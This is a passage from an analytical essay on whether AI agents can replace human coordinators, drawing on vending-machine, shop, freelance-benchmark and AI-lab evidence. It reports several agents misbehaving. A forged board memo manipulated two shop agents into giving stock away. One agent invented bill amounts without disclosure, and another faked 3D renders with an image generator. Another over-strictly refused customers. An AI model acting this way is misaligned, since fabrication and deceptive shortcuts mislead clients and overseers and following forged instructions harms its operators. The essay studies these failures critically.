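Anthropic suspects, plausibly, that many of the bad decisions came from training the models to be helpful, which made them treat customers as a friend would. If a customer tells a sad story about a broken mug, Claudius believes it and asks Seymour for permission to give a refund. Seymour then reads the same story and is just as inclined to be kind. A rule that makes Claudius look up the cost of the mug works differently, because it adds a fact that neither agent had considered.

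Suppose 100 of Claudius's decisions in a month are mistakes. A manager who independently catches half of them leaves 50. But if 80 of the mistakes come from being too accommodating, and the manager has the same tendency, it may catch none of those and half of the other 20. That leaves 90 mistakes, even though the shop now pays for a second agent.

Some of the mistakes in the office followed this pattern. An engineer proposed that the shop fix a price in advance for an onion trade in January. Claudius saw no problem, and Seymour called the idea "brilliant" and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Another employee then told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958, and Seymour cancelled the plan. At other times the two agents made each other worse. They sometimes chatted all night, congratulating each other on their "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions.

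In December 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the arrangement in their newsroom. The agents started with $1,000. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. According to the Journal, someone produced a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's authority to approve spending and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed it on, the two agents discussed it, and Seymour accepted it, after which everything in the machine was free.

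A model might still be able to supervise a copy of itself. Seymour mostly had Claudius's version of events, and a manager that saw different information, such as the shop's bank balance instead of the customer's story, might have refused more often. Cursor gave its AI reviewers different information for a similar reason.

CEO-Bench, a simulation built by Princeton University researchers, gives some independent support for fixed rules. An AI agent starts with $1 million and runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. It sets prices, buys advertising and negotiates with large customers, and must infer how satisfied customers are from complaints and cancellations. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most of the models went bankrupt, and that a simple program with fixed rules and no AI beat nearly all of them.

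But a fixed rule reflects somebody's judgement. People at Anthropic noticed that Claudius was quoting prices too quickly, worked out why and told it what to check. They were still coordinating the shop, but by occasionally changing the instructions instead of approving each sale. If they did this well, the AI manager had fewer decisions left to improve.

### Shops with human employees

*Andon Labs lance Pion*, an account of Andon Labs' work, reports that the best models were running the office vending machine at a profit by late 2025. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the machine in June 2026, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He has a commercial interest in that opinion, because his company builds AI-run businesses and has since opened its platform for running them to outsiders. Nobody has published a comparison with a person running the same machine.

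In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that when about 25 Fortune journalists placed orders with another of the company's agents at once, it lost track of several and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then rushed to order everything the night before the items were due. Petersson said that the agent does well with a single task but struggles with a hundred in parallel. This is a problem for an AI coordinator, whose main advantage over a person should be the ability to manage more work at once. Andon Labs' newer businesses divide the work between a lead agent and others for purchasing, customers and logistics. This may help, but the company hasn't reported how often the lead agent catches the others' mistakes.

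Andon Labs' shops are harder to run than a vending machine. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna had a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000 to spend, a credit card and two human employees. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

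One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then forgotten it. Luna gave warnings and arranged more training, but did nothing more until people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. Petersson thought a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

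Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than Seymour's, but had the same tendency to be lenient. This time there was a procedure, but nothing made Luna consult it at the right moment. Claudius's price checks were more useful because its instructions required them for each new product.

The shop hasn't made a profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. The balance fell by about $8,000 a month, though the early months probably included the cost of furniture and stock. This is weak evidence about Luna's ability, because a person might also have lost money selling candles and board games at that rent.

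The employees' accounts are more informative about who coordinates the work. Luna tracks deliveries and deals with suppliers. One clerk, Felix Carson, sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back because that would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Carson calls Luna a decent manager who is flexible about time off, but also says it is almost as if he runs the store and the AI has a checklist.

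At the company's café in Stockholm, the AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, adds that Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches, and that the baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

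So the people in these shops often noticed mistakes, which Seymour had failed to do for Claudius. They worked under the AI manager, but they could see the kitchen and thought differently from the model, so they caught errors that another copy of it might well have missed. These stories are a biased sample, since sensible orders don't make the news, but they still make it hard to agree with Petersson that the businesses run without human decision-makers.

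### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs tested the newest models without human help. Each of three models started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The agents chose what to sell, built the websites, bought the advertising and could create further agents. After 77 hours, every business had lost money. The loss and sales figures come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the revenue figures from Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

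| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The models no longer shared the same faults. Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it didn't yet have, much as Claudius had. GPT-6.2 Astra was cautious, and interpreted a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned customers away. It also asked for human help 21 times, although the rules allowed none. It came first because it spent the least. A manager and a worker based on these two models might correct each other, or they might argue, but the experiment didn't include that combination.

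Claude Fable 5.2 came closer to a profit than the table suggests. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same advertisements would have brought in about $1,640. Its five businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so if the extra sales had cost nothing to fulfil, they would have almost broken even. These figures exclude the cost of running the model. Three days is also very little time for a new business to find customers, and a person starting from nothing might not have made a profit either.

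### The forecast of 1958

In 1958, when large companies were installing their first computers for clerical work, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the Harvard Business Review that information technology would reduce the number of middle managers by the late 1980s.

Nearly all of the 1,000 largest American companies reported cutting staff from the early 1980s on, and many people blamed computers. But *Middle Management Downsizing*, a study in *Management Science*, notes that three decades of research had produced inconsistent findings, and that some earlier work had found that computers increased the number of middle managers. One possible reason is that a computer makes each report cheaper to produce, so a firm may ask for more reports and need people to act on them.

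In *AI agents need middle managers too*, published in October 2026, Kai-Fu Lee called the forecast early and only half right, because computers took over many of the managers' tasks without replacing the managers. He thinks this time may be different. He says a company needs middle managers mainly because no executive can read every document or talk to every employee, and information gets worse each time someone passes it up a level. AI can read the meeting transcripts and support tickets directly, so Lee expects fewer layers, with executives at the top and, below them, individuals who are each responsible for one outcome, such as a product or a market.

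His example is a system with access to all of his own company's records. It found that two teams had spent three months building the same feature, and had repeated each other's mistakes, without anyone noticing. The finding was useful, since OpenAI's reviewers could miss this kind of conflict when they saw finished tickets one at a time, but somebody still had to decide which team should stop.

Lee argues that managers become more valuable as AI does more of the work, because people will still have to exercise judgement, take responsibility, build trust and deal with partners and customers. He runs the AI company 01.AI and has a book coming out about how companies should change, so he has reasons to make the change sound large and welcome. He doesn't say whether 01.AI now has fewer managers. His other evidence is that Google briefly removed its managers, which happened before AI coordinators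 existed.

Even if Lee is right about what managers will do, there could be far fewer of them. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, and a manager spends four hours a week on each person who reports to them. In a 40-hour week, each manager can handle ten people, so the firm needs 100 managers, ten more to manage them and one at the top, or 111 in all. If 2.75 of the four hours go to collecting and reconciling information, and AI takes that over, each manager can handle 32 people. The firm then needs 32 managers and one at the top. Those 33 spend all their time on judgement and relationships, as Lee hopes, but the other 78 have lost their jobs or found different ones.

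Petersson told Fortune's audience of executives that a future chief operating officer may not have many colleagues, and that the danger to existing companies comes from new ones with almost no people. He estimated that full replacement was zero years away for a vending machine company, about two for a firm like Walmart and about five for health care. Nothing in Andon Labs' results supports the estimates for Walmart-like firms or health care.

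He also suggested that large companies let an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one and look for where it fails. This would be cheap and fairly safe, and it would give firms some of the comparison the shops lack. A shadow manager could show that it would have noticed the duplicated feature in the first week, but it would be harder to find out whether the two teams would have listened to it.

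## The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects done without a human coordinator

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals have already finished, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. While the agents work, nobody splits up the job for them, corrects them or answers their questions. This is similar to running a shadow copy of a business, which would try AI on work that people were also doing.

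### 240 finished jobs

Most of the projects came from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work, at an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checking and some additions from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Half took the professional less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200, but a few large jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio and architecture.

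The AI gets the client's brief and any files that came with it. In one project, it has to redesign a bathroom and furnish an apartment, starting from a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The client wants three bathroom designs with pictures of each, six furniture layouts, and detailed plans for the lighting, electrical outlets and floors. The detailed plans all have to match the layout the AI picks as final. The AI therefore has to divide up the work and make the parts fit together, as well as produce the drawings.

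Three people then independently compare the AI's delivery with the professional's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as the job they had ordered. The AI's work is allowed small flaws if the professional's has similar ones. The share of projects that pass is the AI's automation rate. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time and took 11.4 minutes on average. They were this quick partly because the early deliveries often had glaring faults, and a judge could stop at the first serious one.

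### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model had passed 99 of the 240 projects, or 41.3%. With 240 projects, chance could move that score by about six percentage points either way, much less than the model's lead over the other models.

| Model | Published | Automation rate |
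|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reports that the same four models lead the index's own ranking of 10 November. It also cites the Center for AI Safety's statement that the score doubles every three months. That pace can't last much longer, because the score can double only once more before reaching 100%.

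The agents also had much greater resources. In 2025, a delivery cost $2.34 on average to produce. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an agent could work for up to 24 hours, use more than 30 professional programs and spend $50 per project, or $150 if it was Fable 5. A second agent now checked the files against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

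Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from a larger budget and from giving an AI some of the coordinator's work, but nobody has measured how much. The later jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 probably has more to do with the model. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its strongest lead agent and says it can coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand other agents. That ability may have helped on projects with many pieces, though better design judgment could have helped just as much.

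### Why judges rejected the work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. A delivery could have more than one fault.

| Fault | Share of deliveries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Damaged or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
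| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

Most of these faults seem to come from poor work on individual parts of a project. An agent that can't draw well will deliver a bad drawing however well somebody organises its work. The inconsistent house is instead a failure to make the parts fit together. Anyone who opened the empty files or very short videos before delivery would have noticed the problem. A human coordinator could have caught many of these faults in a minute, and the AI critic now catches some of them.

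The Center for AI Safety also found in July that the agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the professional more hours. They couldn't do some short jobs, such as writing down the notes of a recorded piece of music, but finished some long ones within minutes. Since longer projects usually have more pieces to fit together, this suggests that missing skills still mattered more than poor coordination, although hours are only a rough measure of how many pieces a project has.

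That may be changing. Welingelichte Kringen says the hardest remaining projects are those with many files that have to match, such as building plans or a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. Integration plausibly causes a larger share of the failures once the agents can do the individual parts, but there are no percentages to confirm this.

None of the four categories covers misunderstanding the client. Some deliveries did ignore what the client had supplied, such as floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches. But the briefs made misunderstandings less likely than in ordinary work, because the researchers had checked that each contained everything needed to finish the job.

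### Whether an AI can approve the work

The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate the judging. Its AI judge opened both deliveries in the proper programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The center adjusted the judge until it agreed with human judges on the overall pass rate of four older models, then tested it on two newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliveries, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

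Even if the judge passed every good delivery from GPT-5.5, about 65% of the deliveries it passed were bad ((17.9 − 6.25) / 17.9). A firm that relied on it would send most of its customers work they could reject. The judge was much better at ranking the models, so a developer could still use it to check whether a new version had improved.

One of GPT-5.5's deliveries could easily mislead a judge. The model had to build a 3D model of the redesigned bathroom and make realistic pictures from it. The pictures looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made them with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and unfinished. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model and look around in it. The center thinks AI judges fail at this because they are bad at using the same programs as the AI workers.

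An AI critic can be useful even if it isn't reliable enough to give final approval. It improves the work whenever it points out a real flaw, even if it misses others. The person who approves the work has to catch every serious flaw.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap between mostly good work and acceptable work when it tested models on its own employees' tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the checklists for these tasks. A report that meets two thirds of its requirements may still need a person to finish it. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

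### The competitor that the index leaves out

The index compares an AI working alone with a professional. It doesn't score a third option open to firms, which is to hire a professional who directs the AI. That person could use the AI for the parts it does well, redo the parts it does badly and check every file before sending it. A 41.3% automation rate therefore doesn't show that human coordinators are uncompetitive on 41.3% of projects, or that they are safe on the rest.

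The index also leaves out much of what coordinators do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded project management and jobs that need a team or conversations with the client. They also told the agents not to ask questions. If the heat-pump report were in the index, either the brief would already include instructions for countries that offer loans or the agent would have to guess. An agent that could ask might have saved some of its failed projects with one message, so this rule may lower the AI's scores as well as inflate them.

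(The researchers also excluded most kinds of writing, in this case because AI could already do many of those jobs. For that part of the freelance market, the index is too pessimistic about AI.)

A lot of coordination goes into the client's brief before the test begins. The apartment brief specifies the number of layouts, the contents of each plan, the units of measurement and the file formats. Somebody had already decided that the client needed a lighting plan. An AI that does well on the index can organise a job after a person has defined it. Gwern and Drexler disagree about who will define the job, and the index doesn't test that.

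### People and agents on the same tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, come closer to making the missing comparison. They gave the same 16 tasks to 48 people and four AI agents, with three people on each task. The tasks included analysing stock prices, checking attendance records, and designing a logo and a company's web page. The people could use any tools, including AI.

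On tasks that both the agents and people finished successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents whose costs the researchers could measure. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's.

Some failures would have been hard for a busy client to notice. An agent that couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports it was given, so it looked for other versions online. The human workers were better at guessing what a client would want without being told. Two out of three made the web page work on phones and tablets, while every agent's page worked only on laptops.

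The people used AI in about a quarter of their work. Those who gave it a single step, such as finding ideas for a design, worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower because they spent so much time checking and repairing the result. In Demirer and colleagues' model, handing over a long chain of steps saves time as long as the final check stays short. For the people who handed over whole tasks, the check seems to have taken too long.

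The slowdown is weak evidence, though. If a quarter of the 48 people used AI and three quarters of those used it for single steps, only about three people handed over whole tasks. They also chose to do so, and Wang and colleagues suspect they knew less about the work to begin with.

The researchers then tried dividing the steps between a person and an agent, using data-analysis tasks that Manus had failed. In their example, Manus got stuck finding the right files, so a person found them and Manus then did the analysis correctly. Together they finished 68.7% faster than the person alone, so a task that takes a person an hour would take about 19 minutes.

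This was a favourable test, because the researchers already knew where the agent would get stuck. A coordinator usually has to find that out, sometimes by letting the agent fail. But the example shows why a human coordinator can be worth paying for even when the AI does most of the work. One missing step had made the agent's whole attempt worthless, and the person needed to supply only that step.

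OpenAI made a similar estimate with GDPval, its test of AI on tasks from many professions. According to the notes to the podcast Justified Posteriors, using GPT-5 in a workflow with a person could improve speed by 39% and cost by 63%. All of these agents date from 2025, and people would have to step in much less often with a model that passes 41.3% of the index's projects.

None of these studies keeps the model and the budget fixed and changes only who coordinates. The people in Wang and colleagues' study chose their own AI tools, and the index has no people directing AI. A fair trial would give a group of professionals and a lead agent the same model and budget, let both ask the client questions, and count how many deliveries from each the clients accepted.

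### When a person makes the result worse

Older research gives reason to doubt that a person always helps. MIT Sloan reports that *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, and found that the pairs did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

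Suppose an AI answers 90% of questions correctly and a person 80%. If the person replaces a tenth of the AI's answers at random, the pair gets 89% right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8). If the person instead replaces only the tenth that are wrong, and gets 80% of those right, the pair reaches 98%. A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can therefore improve its results, but only if they know when to overrule it.

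The human-AI pairs did gain when people were better than the AI at the task. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the pairs often fell short on decisions and showed more promise on creative work.

Both conditions for a gain hold for most of the index. Its projects mainly require creative work, and the professional still does better than the best AI on 58.7% of them. A professional who directs AI should therefore do well on these projects for now. The same research suggests that this advantage could become a disadvantage once the AI is better than the professional, as eventually happened with many players in freestyle chess. But the review covers experiments from 2024 or earlier, and many concerned single decisions, such as whether to accept an AI's advice. A coordinator who works on one project for hours has more chances to learn where the AI goes wrong.

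### One advertisement, three ways to buy it

One project in the index is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Suppose a professional would charge $200 and take 11.5 hours, which are the index's medians and come to about $17.40 an hour. Suppose also that an AI attempt costs $40, takes 3 hours and has a 41.3% chance of being acceptable, and that the client spends $10 worth of time checking each delivery.

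The client can hire the professional, try the AI first and hire the professional only if the AI fails, or hire the professional to direct the AI and repair its work. The third option takes 4 hours of the professional's time and 3 hours of the AI's, and costs $70 for the professional plus $40 for the AI. As in the index, whatever the professional delivers is acceptable.

| Arrangement | Average cost | Average time | Longest time |
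|---|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | $210 | 11.5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| AI alone, then a professional if it fails | $173 | 9.8 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Professional who directs AI | $120 | 7 hours | 7 hours |

The person who directs AI wins here, but the result depends on how long the repairs take. Both arrangements with AI start with the same $50 for one attempt and one check. After that, the client pays either for the professional's hours or for the risk of having to start again with a professional. If h is the number of hours the professional needs and a is the AI's acceptance rate, it is cheaper to have the professional direct the AI when

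17.40 × h < 210 × (1 − a)

The professional can spend up to 7.1 hours when the acceptance rate is 41.3%, 4 hours when it is 67%, and only 36 minutes when it is 95%. Better AI also leaves less to repair, so the human coordinator keeps the advantage if repair time falls at least as fast as the AI's failure rate. That becomes difficult if the professional needs half an hour just to understand what the AI has made.

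This is the same trade-off as in the break-even calculation for Gwern's argument, and the AI's price can still change which option is cheapest. If an attempt used up the $150 that Fable 5 was allowed to spend, the professional alone would be cheapest at $210, compared with $230 for the professional with AI and an average of $283 for trying the AI first. On a project at the index's average price of $633, the $150 attempt would be worthwhile, because trying the AI first would cost about $537 instead of $643.

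The client's ability to check the work also matters. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* includes a measure of cost savings that counts the full saving when the AI succeeds and none when it fails. Like the simplest version of the retry calculation, it assumes that checking the work costs nothing. The index's judges could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which an ordinary client doesn't have.

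If the client in the example misses half of the bad deliveries, and each miss costs $300 in wasted advertising, the average cost of trying the AI first rises from $173 to about $200, which wipes out most of the saving. A professional who opens the project files is more likely to find a faked picture or a missing scene, so clients who can't judge the work themselves have the best reason to pay for a human coordinator.

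The freelance market seems to be splitting roughly this way. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that Upwork told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Most of the index's projects would fall into that range. But the volume of AI-assisted services on the platform grew by 72% in a year. One experienced marketing consultant used AI to serve twice as many clients and raised their hourly rate by 20%.

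*Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Both companies benefit if people believe that freelancers can prosper by using AI, and neither finding shows what would have happened to the same projects without it. The article on the Chinese site reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Many freelancers learn to recognise bad work by doing these small jobs.

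## Google DeepMind and other AI labs: where people still steer the work

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but people were still steering most of the work. If firms drop human coordinators as soon as AI can replace them, the companies that build the strongest models should be among the first to do so. They can use a new model months before anyone else, they compete closely, and they know how to build orchestrators, as OpenAI did with Symphony.

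A defender of Gwern's argument could blame weak models or a clumsy setup for the results of the vending machine and freelance experiments, but that is harder to do with the AI labs. However, AI research is also unusually hard to coordinate, because experiments can run for days, their results are often ambiguous, and a bad choice wastes a lot of computing power. People might therefore keep the coordinator's role in the labs and still lose it in easier work.

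### What the 88% counts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind assessed how far AI had automated the company's research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and found that AI was automating some parts of it while people remained involved.

AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code. Yet Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That number seems to come from figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The share of pull requests that engineers handed over completely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, which leaves about 88%.

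It is therefore a share of changes, not of effort. A change in which an engineer corrected one line counts the same as one an engineer wrote entirely. That is also why both percentages can be true. If all changes were the same size, agents could have written all the code in 12 of every 100 changes and about 72% of the code in the other 88.

A person checks every change before release, including the other 12%. If those changes had each once taken engineers as much time as any other and now took none, the engineers could make about 13.5% more changes (0.119 / 0.881). Review takes up some of that gain, though AI presumably also saves time on the changes that people still steer.

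The share of changes that agents handle alone is rising, but two figures are too few to establish how fast it will grow. It would reach half in about three and a half years if it kept gaining 0.88 percentage points a month, as it did between April and September, or in about 15 months if it kept growing by the same proportion.

### A speed-up too small to confirm

DeepMind tracks its progress with an index that combines 92 tests of its Gemini models' capabilities. Since April 2026 the index has risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributes to more investment and computing power.

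The speed-up may be real even though DeepMind couldn't confirm it. Six months is a short time to detect a 30% change, and DeepMind based its assessment on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, a small sample for a whole laboratory.

Six weeks later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement (RSI) with the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. In RSI, AI helps to build a better AI, which then helps to build the next one. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had already said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. But Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying "we are pretty far from the end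 state of RSI."

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because AI can make a real contribution to each new model without having changed the pace by enough to measure. The October figures on delegation also stop in September, and Google has released newer models since. An executive competing with OpenAI and Anthropic has an incentive to sound fast in an interview, while signs of rapid self-improvement in a safety report could oblige the lab to take stricter precautions. I would give more weight to the measured 30% than to either description of it.

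### Eight times the code, twice the progress

Anthropic has reported larger gains. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production systems as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic says these figures probably overstate the true gain.

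A LessWrong discussion of work by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, gives the example of engineers who used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else. If progress needs both in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding can only double the rate of progress. For faster coding alone to make progress eight times as fast, coding would have had to take up at least seven eighths of the engineers' time. Some of the extra code probably tests ideas that nobody would previously have thought worth the effort, which is useful but doesn't produce eight times as many good ideas.

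METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Production code written by AI | Over 75% | Over 80% |
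| Recent pace compared with earlier pace | 1.3 times, not statistically significant | 1.9 times |
| Start of the recent period | April 2026 | October 2025 |
| Who made the estimate | The lab itself | METR |

The two paces come from different indexes and periods, so the gap between them is only approximate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other labs. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

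METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it lasted. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

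In informal polls, Anthropic's employees thought they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the overall gain could be much smaller. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, it alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, a twelvefold speed-up in 46% of the work would produce about the same gain if the other 54% went no faster.

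### Where people still decide

Much of that other work is deciding what the code is for. According to the iXBT article, people at DeepMind remain essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training. METR found a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where AI works mainly as a research assistant and people stay in control, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

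People also assign the computing power, at least when the amounts are large. In *Sundar Pichai*, an interview with Kantrowitz, Pichai said Google was giving up short-term cloud revenue to keep chips for frontier AI. That is a decision about the company's purpose, and an orchestrator that starts experiments in order of priority couldn't make it unless someone specified how much the revenue matters.

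Anthropic has shown that AI can sometimes run research after people choose the problem. It gave agents an unsolved problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week, or 80 hours of work if each worked 40. The agents came close to solving it, though they worked for more than 800 hours in total. Even so, they did work that a research manager would normally have had to divide up and follow.

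DeepMind has so far remained among the leading labs despite all this. Argon beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models on several kinds of benchmark when it came out, according to Kantrowitz, even though people had steered nearly nine in ten of the lab's code changes. This supports human coordinators less than it seems to, because the rivals use them too. A better comparison would be between two labs with similar models and numbers of chips, only one of which had let AI choose its experiments.

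### Is AI's judgement still too poor?

The simplest explanation for this steering is that AI isn't good enough at the decisions people still make. Argon solved only about half the tasks in one of DeepMind's internal tests. If a lab's agents often choose bad experiments, it would be foolish to let them choose just to save a researcher a few hours.

Success on separate problems also doesn't guarantee faster progress in a whole field. In August, METR (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation, the work of making computations more efficient. This puzzled METR because researchers using a simple model had reported advances on all five optimisation problems they tried.

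The direct way to test this explanation is to give people and an AI the same number of chips, let each choose a series of experiments, and compare the improvements. If the people's experiments produce more improvements, AI's judgement is the problem. DeepMind's delegation figures could also help if it published them by week. A jump in the share of fully delegated changes just after each new model comes out would suggest the models' ability had been limiting delegation, while a steady rise between releases would suggest engineers were getting used to delegating.

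Many people inside the labs expect AI's judgement to improve soon. Most researchers interviewed for a report by Gladstone AI, including some from Anthropic and DeepMind, thought recursive self-improvement would emerge within three to 12 months. By March 2028, OpenAI is aiming to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but says the resulting acceleration is less well understood.

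### When the chips are the limit

Faster coordination could also be nearly worthless when computing power is the bottleneck. Suppose an experiment occupies a set of chips for five days, and a researcher then takes four hours to read the result and choose the next experiment. An AI that chose instantly would save 4 of every 124 hours, so the chips could complete about 3% more experiments. If the researcher kept a few approved experiments in a queue, the chips would never sit idle and the AI would save no chip time.

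When a shortage of chips limits how many experiments a lab can run, its progress depends on how well it chooses them. If a lab can run 100 experiments a month and 10% of its human coordinators' choices succeed, it gets 10 improvements. An AI whose choices succeed 8% of the time would produce 8, however fast it chose, while one whose choices succeed 12% of the time would produce 12. The shortage therefore protects human coordinators from being replaced by an AI that is only faster, but not by one with better judgement.

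Agents also compete with experiments for chips. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, spoke of a training team asking for a quota of Argon's time instead of raw chips. Somebody then has to decide whether a chip is better used to run an experiment or to run the agent that plans one.

Pichai's remarks support the idea that computing power is the limit. He said everyone was short of it, because the chips available in 2026 reflected decisions he had made in 2024. DeepMind's explanation for Argon's above-trend score also fits this idea. METR's findings fit less well, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic still needed a growing supply of chips, but apparently it also learned to get more out of them.

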